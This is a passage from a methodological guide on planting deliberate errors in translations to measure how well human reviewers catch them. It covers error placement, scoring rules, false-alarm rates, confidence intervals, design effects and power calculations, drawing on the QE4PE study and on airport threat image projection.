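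Suppose 40 Italian and 40 Dutch reviewers each see 13 errors, one of which is a missing negation, and the tester wants to check whether that error is equivalent in the two directions. The table groups the reviewers by how many of the other 12 errors they caught.

| Other errors caught | Italian: caught the negation | Italian: missed it | Dutch: caught the negation | Dutch: missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
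| 0–6 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| 7–12 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| All reviewers | 23 | 17 | 23 | 17 |

The error was harder to catch in Dutch than in Italian, although the overall catch rates were identical. Among the less thorough reviewers, 50% of the Italians and 30% of the Dutch caught it. Among the more thorough reviewers, 80% of the Italians and 67% of the Dutch did. The overall rates matched only because a larger share of the Dutch reviewers were thorough.

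The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these comparisons into one figure. For each row, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of Italian reviewers who caught and missed the error, *C* and *D* the same numbers for Dutch, and *N* the total. The combined odds ratio is the sum of *AD*/*N* over the rows divided by the sum of *BC*/*N*:

(15 × 7/40 + 8 × 10/40) / (15 × 3/40 + 2 × 20/40) = 4.625 / 2.125 ≈ 2.2.

At a similar level of thoroughness, an Italian reviewer's odds of catching the negation are about 2.2 times a Dutch reviewer's. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In a real test, the tester would also calculate the ratio's uncertainty and, with enough reviewers, use narrower score groups.

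This method can find errors that differ from the rest, but it can't show that the whole set is equally hard to notice in both directions. If every error is easier to notice in Italian, the Italian reviewers will catch more of the other errors too, and the calculation will rate them as more thorough. To show that the whole set is equivalent, the tester needs some errors that the earlier checks have already shown to be equivalent, or a separate measure of the reviewers' skill.

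The method also needs far more people than most translation studies have. Educational testers usually want hundreds of people per group, while QE4PE had 12 core editors per language, split across four conditions. A study of that size can still look for errors that go against the general pattern.

The missing negation in QE4PE is one such error. It was the only error with an oracle highlight in Italian but not in Dutch, although the Dutch professionals changed far more of the errors overall. Deleting the negation may have left an ungrammatical sentence in Italian but a fluent one in Dutch, which would explain the difference.

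Another possible explanation is that a missing word can't be highlighted. A Dutch editor who put *geen* back in the middle of the sentence would not have changed any existing word, so there may have been nothing to highlight. An Italian editor who put *Non* back at the start would also have had to lowercase the next word, which could have produced a highlight. Sarti and colleagues released the oracle professionals' edits, so someone who reads Italian and Dutch could check what each of them did.

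### Reversing the direction

QE4PE tested translation from English into two languages. Testing translation from Italian into English would require new errors, because an edit that reads naturally in Italian may not in English. Deleting *non* from *Il farmaco non ha ridotto il dolore* leaves a natural sentence, but deleting "not" from "The drug did not reduce the pain" leaves "The drug did reduce the pain", whose odd emphasis might make a reviewer look twice. "The drug reduced the pain" is a better error to seed.

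Copying a number unchanged can also have opposite effects in the two directions. An English "1.125" copied into Italian becomes a thousand times too large, while an Italian "1.125", meaning one thousand one hundred and twenty-five, becomes a thousand times too small when copied into English. In a dosage, the first error could cause an overdose and the second could leave the patient untreated.

Pronouns are a further difficulty. Italian usually leaves out the subject, so *Ha dimenticato la dose* can mean that he or she forgot the dose, but English needs a pronoun. If the tester changes "she" to "he", the reviewer can't catch the error from that sentence alone and has to remember who the patient is. In a translation into Italian, there may be no pronoun to change, and the tester would have to change the gender of an adjective instead.

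The source documents have to change too. Documents originally written in Italian would be a fairer test than QE4PE's Italian translations, which contain machine errors and follow the English closely. The content would then differ between the two directions. The tester can match the documents for subject, length and difficulty, but not sentence by sentence.

Machine translation also tends to be better into English than out of it, which is partly why Sarti and colleagues chose their directions. Reviewers working into English may therefore see fewer native errors. A seeded error might stand out more, or reviewers might trust the translation and check it less. Applying the same quality filter in both directions would reduce this difference, but it might select unusually difficult documents for translation into English.

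Reversing the direction usually means changing the reviewers. All the QE4PE editors worked into their native language, so an equivalent test into English would need native English speakers who read Italian. Translators who work in both directions could review both sets, but they would be working into their native language in only one. Compared with a native English speaker, an Italian translator checking an English translation will understand the source more easily but may be less sensitive to awkward English. Because source-dependent errors read fluently, understanding the source could matter more for catching them, and the Italian translator might even catch more of them.

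## Placing the errors and running the review

Even well-chosen errors can give a misleading result if the tester bunches them together, leaves traces in the file, or plants so many that reviewers start looking for them. A badly run test can also harm later readers by leaving planted errors that the reviewers missed in the text.

### The steps in order

1. Select segments from the whole job, including its beginning and end. Judging by the document numbers, seven of QE4PE's 13 errors were in documents 13 to 23 and none were in documents 2 to 12. Dividing the job into equal blocks and drawing a segment at random from each one avoids this kind of bunching.
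2. Insert the errors from the saved list into a copy of the translation, and add each one's segment number to the list. Keep the original file where nobody will edit it.
3. Validate the copy by having software compare it with the original. The only differences should be the ones on the list. Then open the copy in the reviewers' editing tool. If the spellchecker underlines a corrupted acronym, choose another error, because reviewers could catch that one without looking at the source.
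4. Randomize the order of the documents and, if there are several versions, which reviewers get which. Otherwise an error may seem hard to catch only because everyone reached it when they were tired.
5. Brief the reviewers with the usual instructions, deadline and pay. A special reminder to check the numbers would raise the detection rate for numbers.
6. Run the review without telling anyone how they are doing, and keep all their queries. A reviewer who writes to ask whether a dosage is right has noticed the problem, even if they leave the text alone.
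7. Remove every seeded error that remains before anyone else uses the text.
8. Debrief the reviewers individually. Show them each error beside its source, and let them challenge any that they consider acceptable. If a challenge succeeds, drop that error from everyone's results.

### How many errors to plant

QE4PE seeded errors in 12 of 325 segments (3.7%), or about one error per 520 words. Other tests have used far higher rates. In the physicians' study, 22% of the AI-drafted messages contained a serious error. Heavy seeding costs less, because the tester pays for the review of five segments per altered segment at 20%, compared with 27 at 3.7%. But it may make reviewers look better than they are.

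People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Real targets can be even rarer. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

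Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity does not reliably reduce people's ability to tell a target from a distractor, but it makes them demand more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. The average shift was large (1.8 standard deviations), but small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests that the true figure is lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

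Planting targets can partly reverse the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. When every extra trial had the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. In another experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the extra trials. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. Detection of the more common letter improved even among students who received no feedback and could not tell the extra trials from the rest.

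If translation works the same way, a reviewer who keeps coming across swapped digits will start looking for them. The detection rate for number errors will then be higher than in ordinary work, while the rate for missing negations may not change.

Reviewing a translation is a very different task, though. Participants in search experiments usually decide within seconds whether a target is present, and most of the time there isn't one, whereas post-editors constantly find something to fix. The graders of QE4PE's unedited Italian translations marked 150 errors in 148 segments, so errors were common and only those that reverse a fact were rare. Even in visual search, the effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions were missed no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

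To measure the effect of density, a tester could give two groups of reviewers the same 325 segments with the same 13 errors, but add another 52 errors to one group's text. The tester would score only the 13 shared errors. If the group with more errors in its text caught more of those 13, density would be the likely reason. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to plant at most one error per document and to keep altered segments below about 5% of the total.

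### Threat images at airports

The longest-running test of this kind in practical use is threat image projection, which airports use to check their security officers. While an officer screens real luggage, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the officer reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fake. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to activate the system fully in 2003, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a government report from that year. Many countries now require it.

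The planted images make threats less rare, give officers feedback, and produce a hit rate for each officer. At many European airports, an officer whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Hit rates are high, at 88% in the airport the researchers studied, but some of the images are easy to recognize as fakes. The researchers had 51 officers rate 600 images. By the officers' average ratings, 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a threat placed where no terrorist would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose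 items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag or suitcase.

Baggage screeners who learn to recognize planted images can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for screeners, far above the 12% implied by a hit rate of 88% on planted images. The two figures come from different tests, so screeners' ability to recognize planted images may explain only a small part of the gap.

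Translations can have the same problem. If a planted error changes an instruction to "take ibuprofen" but the next sentence still warns that the combination can cause stomach bleeding, reviewers can spot the error from the contradiction.

The airports' experience also shows that a testing program needs good records. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports had not been submitting their results to the national database as required, which limited the TSA's ability to use them for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

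Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, but performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it works. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets was no better than having two people screen each case.

### Spreading the errors across several copies

A tester can study many errors without showing all of them to every reviewer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used this principle to test 12 AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors across 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning.

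Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general text. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For numbers, a subtle error might change the second decimal place, a clear one might turn −1.5 into −5.1, and a blatant one might give percentages that add up to 115. Across the three altered copies, each type of error appeared once at each level of severity. The researchers could therefore test 12 errors per paper while keeping each copy close to a normal paper, with about one error every three pages in a typical astrophysics paper. The clean copies showed how often the systems raised false alarms.

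An AI model proposed each error, and a simple program, the validator, checked it. The validator accepted a change only if the original wording occurred exactly once in the paper, the new wording was different, the citation markers stayed the same, and the altered file still produced a readable document. These checks catch botched edits, but they don't establish that the new wording is wrong. For one "subtle" citation error, the AI deleted "Schechter-like" from a description of a mathematical model. The shorter sentence is less precise but arguably still true, so a reviewer could reasonably let it stand. Translators therefore still need to judge each error that passes the checks.

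The severity labels only partly matched how hard the errors were to catch. Among the general errors in the machine-learning papers, the systems caught 71% of those labelled subtle, 45% of those labelled clear and 81% of those labelled blatant. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to see, while the clear errors included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. Translation testers should therefore rate harm and difficulty separately.

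Zubeldia and colleagues also checked whether a blatant error distracted the systems from others in the same copy. The systems detected 47%, 50% and 45% of errors when the worst neighboring error was subtle, clear and blatant, respectively, so they found no measurable effect. Every altered copy contained four errors, so they could not test whether having any neighboring errors at all makes a difference. The result may not apply to people, since human annotators became less willing to accept AI marks after seeing an obvious planted error.

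Human reviewers cannot read all four copies, because they would remember the text. An AI system can start afresh with each copy. With people, the tester can rotate the copies among four groups instead:

| Reviewers | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Clean | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
| Group 2 | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Clean |
| Group 3 | Copy B | Copy C | Clean | Copy A |
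| Group 4 | Copy C | Clean | Copy A | Copy B |

Suppose each document has 20 segments and each altered copy has one error. Every reviewer then sees three errors in 80 segments, about the same density as in QE4PE, but the whole test covers 12 errors. Each error also has a control, because three of the four groups see the same sentence without it. If many reviewers in those groups change the correct sentence, an edit to the version with the error is weak evidence that the reviewer noticed the error.

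### When reviewers have AI help

If reviewers normally see highlights or suggested corrections, the tester must insert the errors before running the software that generates those aids. If the tester inserts them afterwards, the software will have processed the original wording, and most of the planted errors will have no highlight. Inserting errors afterwards can show whether reviewers rely too heavily on highlights, but not how reviewers and software perform together. The tester should rerun the software on whole documents, since changing one sentence can alter what it marks in the next.

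Sarti and colleagues followed the right order in QE4PE, but one result should be interpreted cautiously. The unsupervised method, which relies on the translation model's uncertainty, caught all 13 errors in both languages while highlighting only 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch. Even if each error had a 50% chance of touching a highlight, the chance of covering all 13 in one language would be about 1 in 8,000.

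The method was much less successful with other problems. Its highlights covered 37% of the characters that Italian editors changed when they worked without highlights, and 31% for Dutch. Characters are a stricter unit than whole errors, and editors also change things that are not wrong, but the gap between these results and 13 out of 13 is still large.

The method may have responded to the fact that a person had altered the text. A translation model produces words to which it assigns a high probability, even when they are mistakes, whereas a tester's replacement is usually a word the model would not have produced. The method measures how much the logarithm of a word's probability varies between runs, and it can vary far more for improbable words. A change in probability from 0.98 to 0.96 between runs shifts the logarithm by only 0.02, while a change from 0.01 to 0.001 shifts it by 2.3.

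The same reasoning could explain the highlighted negation error. After *Er werden* ("There were"), the model gave a high probability to *geen* ("no"), so removing *geen* may have made the next word, *significante*, improbable. XCOMET, which does not use the translation model's probabilities, highlighted only eight of the 13 errors in each language.

This is an inference, and Sarti and colleagues do not test it. Because the translation model is open and they released their data, other researchers could do so in several ways:

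- Replace correct words by hand with harmless synonyms that the model considers equally improbable. If the method highlights these as often as the seeded errors, it is detecting unexpected words rather than mistakes.
- Ask the model for alternative translations, and seed critical errors that it produced itself. If the method highlights these less often than similar errors made by hand, the explanation gains support.
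- Count how many of the major native errors marked by the study's graders had a highlight. A share close to 100% would suggest that the method really is good at finding serious errors.

If the explanation is right, these highlights gave editors more help with the seeded errors than they would have with the machine's own errors.

### Telling the reviewers

Reviewers who know about a test may work more carefully than usual. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants detected targets better overall when they were video-recorded, but still missed rare targets more often than common ones. A secret test avoids this problem, but reviewers who discover it may feel tricked by their client and start treating every odd sentence as a trap.

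A general notice is a reasonable compromise. Before the first test, the organization tells reviewers that some jobs will contain added errors, without saying which, and explains what it will do with the results and who will see them. Airport officers work under much the same arrangement. If tests continue for months, the notice should have less effect on how reviewers handle any one job. The organization should still report what reviewers knew alongside the detection rate.

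Research participants also need to give consent. QE4PE's editors gave informed consent and took part anonymously, but the article does not say whether they knew that the texts would contain planted errors. Researchers who need to withhold that detail should get approval from an ethics board, explain the full study design to participants afterwards, and let them withdraw their data.

Using the results to set pay or dismiss people is much harder to justify. A reviewer who catches 60% of critical errors in the long run has about a 10% chance of catching five or fewer on a single test with 13 independent errors. With monthly tests, the chance of at least one such result within a year is about 71%. A low score is a good reason to talk to the reviewer and test again, but one score should never be grounds for dismissal.

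Bonuses could also distort how reviewers check the translation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people search harder for the targets that earn them more. Reviewers who earn a bonus for each planted error they find may concentrate on the types of error they have seen in earlier tests.

The timing of feedback should depend on the purpose of the test. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, when the aim is to improve detection. A tester who wants to measure ordinary performance should wait until the end, since a reviewer who learns about one planted error will look for more.

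### Taking the errors out again

A seeded translation error is in the product itself, so someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss, whereas the fictitious gun in an airport screening test disappears from the screen and leaves the passenger's bag unaffected. If reviewers catch 60% of 13 errors, about five remain in each text, or 52 across ten texts. If the person removing them has a 1% chance of overlooking each one, the chance that at least one reaches a reader is about 41%.

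The safest approach is to test reviewers on a text that nobody will publish, such as an old leaflet. For medical instructions, legal notices and other texts where a mistake could hurt someone, this should be the rule. If the tester has to use live work, the removal check should go as follows:

1. Block publication of the reviewed text until the check is complete. Also keep it out of the translation memory, the database from which translators reuse earlier translations.
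2. Go through the list of seeded errors and read each segment beside its source. Searching for the altered wording isn't enough, because a reviewer may have rephrased the sentence and kept the error, and a missing "not" leaves nothing to search for.
3. Correct every error that remains while keeping the reviewer's other improvements.
4. Check the rest of the document for knock-on changes. A reviewer who sees "12 drops" in one place and a planted "21 drops" in another may "correct" the wrong one.
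5. Have a second person repeat the check from the original list and sign off each error by number. If there were 13 errors, there must be 13 signatures.
6. Delete or clearly label every altered copy, including email attachments and exported files.

If the second person also overlooks 1% of the remaining errors, independently of the first, the chance that at least one of the 52 gets through falls from 41% to about 0.5%. That risk may be acceptable for a company newsletter, but a hospital can avoid it altogether by running the test on an old leaflet.

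## Scoring detections and computing the uncertainty

When the reviewed texts come back, the tester has to decide which seeded errors the reviewers caught. This is not always obvious, because a reviewer can change a sentence without noticing the error in it, or notice the error but fail to correct it.

### Four scoring rules and one edit

Suppose a tester deletes *Non* from an Italian leaflet, so that "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" becomes *Prenda ibuprofene insieme a questo medicinale* ("Take ibuprofen with this medicine"). A reviewer replaces *Prenda* with *Assuma*, a more formal word for "take", and comments that it suits a leaflet better. She also gives the translation she received a score of 85 out of 100. A week earlier, she gave the correct version 90.

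| Scoring rule | What the scorer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Span touched | Did she change any of the words the tester altered? | Caught |
| Error flagged | Did she mark or mention this error? | Missed |
| Meaning restored | Does the final text tell patients not to take ibuprofen? | Missed |
| Score lowered | Did she score this version below the correct one? | Caught |

She did not notice the missing negation, yet she gets credit for it under two of the four rules.

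Software can easily apply the span rule, but a reviewer can satisfy it by accident. Someone who changed 15% of the words at random would touch a one-word error 15% of the time and a three-word error 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). The score rule is no more reliable, because people's scores vary from day to day. The ESA attention checks showed that it can also give a much higher pass rate than a marking rule.

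For post-editing, the main scoring rule should be "meaning restored", since readers see only the final text. Testers should also record whether the reviewer noticed the error, because the right remedy depends on it. For annotation tasks, where reviewers mark errors but don't correct them, "error flagged" is the natural rule.

### Why a person has to check the edits

Sarti and colleagues checked QE4PE's seeded errors by hand. They don't say why, but a program that looked for the original wording would have rejected good repairs that were worded differently, and one that looked for any change would have accepted edits that didn't fix the error.

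In an example from *Post-editing quality* (Koponen and Salmi, 2017), five translation students corrected a Finnish machine translation of instructions for sending material to the BBC. In the English, the sender's name would be published "unless you ask us not to", but the Finnish had lost the negation and meant roughly "except if you ask us to be". All five students changed it, each in a different way. One wrote the equivalent of "ask us not to publish", and another "ask that we not use it". Two replaced "ask" with "forbid", which restores the meaning without any negative word. The fifth chose a suitable verb form but made the sentence ungrammatical by deleting a word. A search for the missing negative would have wrongly scored the two students who wrote "forbid" as having missed the error.

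A scorer therefore needs rules for repairs that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In the table's example, the tester has changed 12 to 21 in a leaflet that should read "Do not take more than 12 drops a day".

| What the reviewer did | Example | Noticed? | Meaning restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected it in other words | "Take at most 12 drops a day" | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected it but made a small slip | 12, with "drops" misspelled | Yes | Yes |
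| Replaced it with another error | "20 drops" | Probably | No |
| Asked about it but left the text alone | "Is it 12 or 21?" | Yes | No |
| Rewrote the sentence and kept the error | "The daily limit is 21 drops" | No | No |
| Rewrote the sentence and got the number right | "The daily limit is 12 drops" | Unclear | Yes |
| Deleted the sentence | Nothing about a limit | Unclear | No |

If an error has two parts, such as two swapped figures, the reviewer has to correct both. Correcting only one shows that they noticed something, but leaves a wrong figure in the text. *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)* (Bodart, Piette and Lefer, 2024) uses a similar principle for grading students. It labels an edit that is partly right and partly wrong "incomplete", a separate category from successful, unsuccessful and missing edits.

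Rewritten sentences are the hardest to score. A reviewer who dislikes the style of a sentence may retranslate it from the English and remove the error without noticing it. This satisfies the main rule, since the reader is just as safe, but it shows less about how the reviewer checks sentences that already read well, which is what a fluent seeded error is meant to test. Keystroke logs can help, since a reviewer who changes only the wrong digits in a number has evidently seen the error. If the logs don't show whether the reviewer saw it, the tester can calculate the detection rate twice, counting rewrites first as detections and then as misses. If 70 of 130 chances end in a correct repair and 9 of the 70 are rewrites, the two rates are 54% and 47%.

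Two people should score the edits independently, without knowing which reviewers had highlights. When Bodart and colleagues had two raters apply their scheme to 30 student texts, the raters chose the same category for 76% of the passages they had both annotated. They disagreed in 73 cases about whether a repair was successful, and a third rater helped to settle the most difficult ones. In 126 cases, only one rater recorded an uncorrected machine error, often because the other's concentration had lapsed. Scorers of a seeded-error test can avoid such oversights by working through the saved list of errors instead of searching each text for problems.

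### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who changes every sentence will touch every seeded error. A detection rate should therefore be reported with a figure for false alarms, meaning changes or error marks where the text was correct.

Koponen and Salmi's study of five students shows two kinds of failure, introducing errors and missing necessary corrections. The student who edited the most words also made the most unnecessary edits that introduced errors. The student who edited the fewest had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, but accounted for more than half of the necessary corrections that the group missed. Across the group, 271 of the 679 edited words (40%) were changed unnecessarily, and 36 of those changes introduced an error. The students were told to keep as much of the machine translation as possible.

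Such damage can cancel out the benefit of reviewing. Lefer and Bodart (2025) found in *Student post-editing corpora* that students' finished texts were sometimes worse than the machine translation, because the students had left errors in place and added new ones.

To measure false alarms, the tester needs sentences known to be correct. The rotating copies described earlier supply them. Two rates follow:

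hit rate = seeded errors flagged / all seeded errors

false-alarm rate = correct sentences flagged / all correct test sentences

The same rule has to apply to both. "Meaning restored" can't be used here, because a correct sentence has no lost meaning to restore.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

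*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

For example, *z*(0.8) is 0.84, the point on a standard normal curve with 80% of the area to its left. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer flags correct and incorrect sentences at the same rate. Suppose two reviewers each see 20 sentences with seeded errors and 20 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
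|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 40% | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.1 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 60% | 5% | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.9 |

Reviewer A catches more errors, but reviewer B is better at telling errors from correct text. B might catch as many as A simply by becoming more willing to flag doubtful sentences. A reviewer who flagged all 40 would have a hit rate of 100% and a *d′* of 0. (The formula breaks down at exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers often add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total first.)

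A higher *d′* doesn't make B the better choice for every job, because *d′* ignores how serious each mistake is. A hospital may prefer eight needless queries to four more missed dosage errors. The measure works better with error marks than with edits, because a post-editor who swaps one good word for another isn't necessarily claiming that the first was wrong.

QE4PE has no false-alarm rate for its seeded errors, because every editor saw the altered version of each sentence. This matters most for the Italian editors, who edited far more with highlights than without, so any extra errors they caught could partly reflect a greater tendency to edit. That would not explain extra catches by the Dutch editors, who edited less with highlights. The released texts could be used to partly check whether editors with highlights also changed more of the correct numbers, names and acronyms elsewhere in the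 documents. If they did, part of the gain would seem to come from indiscriminate editing.

### How uncertain is 34 out of 78?

The QE4PE editors without highlights caught 34 of 78 errors, or 44%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The textbook formula (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For example, these editors caught nothing in 12 chances on the paired acronyms, so the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the underlying rate were certain to be zero.

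*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which uses simulations to compare intervals for small tests of AI models, recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For a rate *p* from *n* observations, the Wilson interval is

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in 34/78 gives

(0.436 + 0.025 ± 0.113) / 1.049,

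or about 33% to 55%. For the paired acronyms, the interval is 0% to 24%.

The 78 results come from six editors who each looked at the same 13 errors. These calculations treat the results as independent, as if each came from a different editor and a different error. But a careful editor will tend to do well on many of the errors, so the thirteenth result from one editor adds less information than the first result from someone new.

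The design effect expresses how much this matters. If each editor sees *m* errors and any two results from the same editor have a correlation of *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With *m* = 13 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2. The 78 results then carry about as much information as 35 independent ones (78/2.2), and the interval widens to about 29% to 60%.

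The 0.1 is a guess, and the answer depends on it. The last column of the table gives the test statistic for the comparison with the highlighted groups, explained below.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | 95% interval for 34 of 78 | *z* for the effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 33–55% | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 31–57% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 29–60% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 26–63% | 1.5 |

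Anyone with the released texts could replace the guessed correlation with an estimate by counting how many errors each of the 24 editors caught. If the editors were equally thorough and each error had the catch rate in the published results, the standard deviation of their totals should be about 1.6 errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between detections by the same editor, it should be about 2.5.

Results can cluster far more strongly than in QE4PE, where correcting for clustering makes the interval only about 1.4 times as wide. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests AI models on games, compares intervals that assume independent trials with intervals that account for clustering among trials with the same game and prompt. For individual models, the intervals that account for clustering were typically about four times as wide.

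Results also cluster by error, because some errors are hard for everyone. Among the editors without highlights, the published catch rates imply that two editors' results on the same error correlated at about 0.34. Six editors saw each error, so this adds 5 × 0.34 to the design effect, raising it from 2.2 to 3.9 and widening the interval to about 25% to 65%. This wider range is the better estimate of how often similar editors would catch other critical errors, but it assumes that the 13 errors were a random sample, and the researchers picked them by hand.

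### Comparing editors with and without highlights

The three groups with highlights together caught 143 of 234 errors (61%), compared with 34 of 78 (44%) for the group without. If highlights made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 177/312, or 56.7%. The standard error of the difference would then be

√( 0.567 × 0.433 × (1/78 + 1/234) ) = 0.065.

The difference of 0.175 is about 2.7 standard errors (*z* = 2.7). If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time. With a design effect of 2.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, *z* falls to 1.8, and that probability rises to about 7%. The 95% interval for the benefit of highlights then runs from about −1 to 36 percentage points.

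That correction is slightly too strict if the question is only about these 13 errors, because all the groups saw the same ones and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Allowing for this brings *z* back to about 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. For critical errors in general, the result still favors highlights but is less certain than *z* = 1.8 suggests, because much of the gain came from a few acronyms.

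### Modeling editors and errors together

A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle both kinds of clustering at once. Let *P* be the probability that reviewer *r* catches error *i*. The model is

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*H*ᵣ + *β*₂*D*ᵣ + *u*ᵣ + *v*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*D*ᵣ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a catch. The terms on the right are:

- *β*₀, the starting level for an average reviewer without highlights and an average error.
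- *β*₁, the effect of highlights. *H*ᵣ is 1 if the reviewer has them and 0 otherwise.
- *β*₂, the average difference between the translation directions. *D*ᵣ is ½ for Italian and −½ for Dutch.
- *u*ᵣ, how much more or less thorough this reviewer is than average.
- *v*ᵢ, how much easier or harder this error is than average.
- *w*ᵢ, the item-by-direction term, which is how much this error departs from the average difference between Italian and Dutch.

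The last three are random effects. The model treats the reviewers and errors in the test as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies, assuming the effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains why to treat test items this way in reasoning experiments, where researchers want to draw conclusions about a whole class of logic problems and not just the ones they used. Seeded errors should be treated the same way because the test is meant to support conclusions about a whole class of errors.

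For example, if *β*₀ is −0.26, an average reviewer has about a 44% chance of catching an average error. Adding a highlight effect of 0.71 raises this to 61%. Without highlights, a reviewer with a *u*ᵣ of 0.5 would have a 56% chance of catching the same error, and an average reviewer would have a 9% chance of catching a very hard error with a *v*ᵢ of −2. Because the model works with odds, its predictions stay between 0% and 100%. Methods that average percentages can produce intervals that go outside this range. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, reports a mean accuracy of 90% with an interval reaching 115%.

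The item-by-direction term serves a similar purpose to the Mantel–Haenszel calculation, but covers all the errors together. If the estimated spread of *w*ᵢ is close to zero, the errors probably matched well across the two languages. A large spread means some errors were much easier in one language, and the tester should inspect those first. Like the Mantel–Haenszel calculation, the model can't separate the effect of better reviewers on *β*₂ from that of a whole set of errors being easier in one direction. A tester who suspects that highlights help more with some errors than others should also let *β*₁ vary between errors.

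Sarti and colleagues used models with random effects for translator and segment to analyze editing time and the amount of editing. Leaving those effects out of the editing-time model cut the share of variation it explained from 93% to 41%, so editing time depended heavily on the translator and the segment. They did not report a similar model for the seeded errors. With only 13 errors and 24 editors, the estimates from such a model would be imprecise, particularly for the spread of *w*ᵢ.

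### How many reviewers a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether highlights raise the detection rate from 44% to 60%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the difference is real. The number of independent observations needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.16² ≈ 150.

A design effect of 2.2 raises that to about 330 observations. If each reviewer sees 13 errors, the tester needs about 25 reviewers per group. QE4PE had six per group, so under the same assumptions, each comparison between two groups had only about a 28% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

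Adding errors is a poor substitute for adding reviewers. With 26 errors per reviewer, the design effect rises to 3.5, and the tester still needs about 20 reviewers per group. No number of errors would bring that below 15, because reviewers differ from one another no matter how precisely the tester measures each one. More errors do cover the different types better, which matters if the result is meant to apply to errors outside the test.

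If each reviewer worked both with and without highlights, on different documents, the test would usually need fewer people, because each reviewer would serve as their own comparison. The tester would have to vary the order and rotate the errors between the two conditions. Reviewers might also carry habits from one condition to the other.

### What 13 errors show about one reviewer

A single reviewer's score is much less precise than a group's. The table gives Wilson intervals for one reviewer, assuming the seeded errors are independent and similar to those in the reviewer's ordinary work.

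| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 13 | 15% | 4–42% |
| 5 of 13 | 38% | 18–64% |
| 8 of 13 | 62% | 36–82% |
| 13 of 13 | 100% | 77–100% |

Only a very low or very high score is good evidence of how thorough a reviewer is. A reviewer who catches 2 of the 13 errors probably misses more than half of such errors in the long run, and one who catches all 13 probably catches most of them. Scores in the middle are compatible with either poor or good performance. A reviewer who catches 10 is not clearly better than one who catches 5, because two equally thorough reviewers would still differ by at least that much about 11% of the time (by Fisher's exact test).

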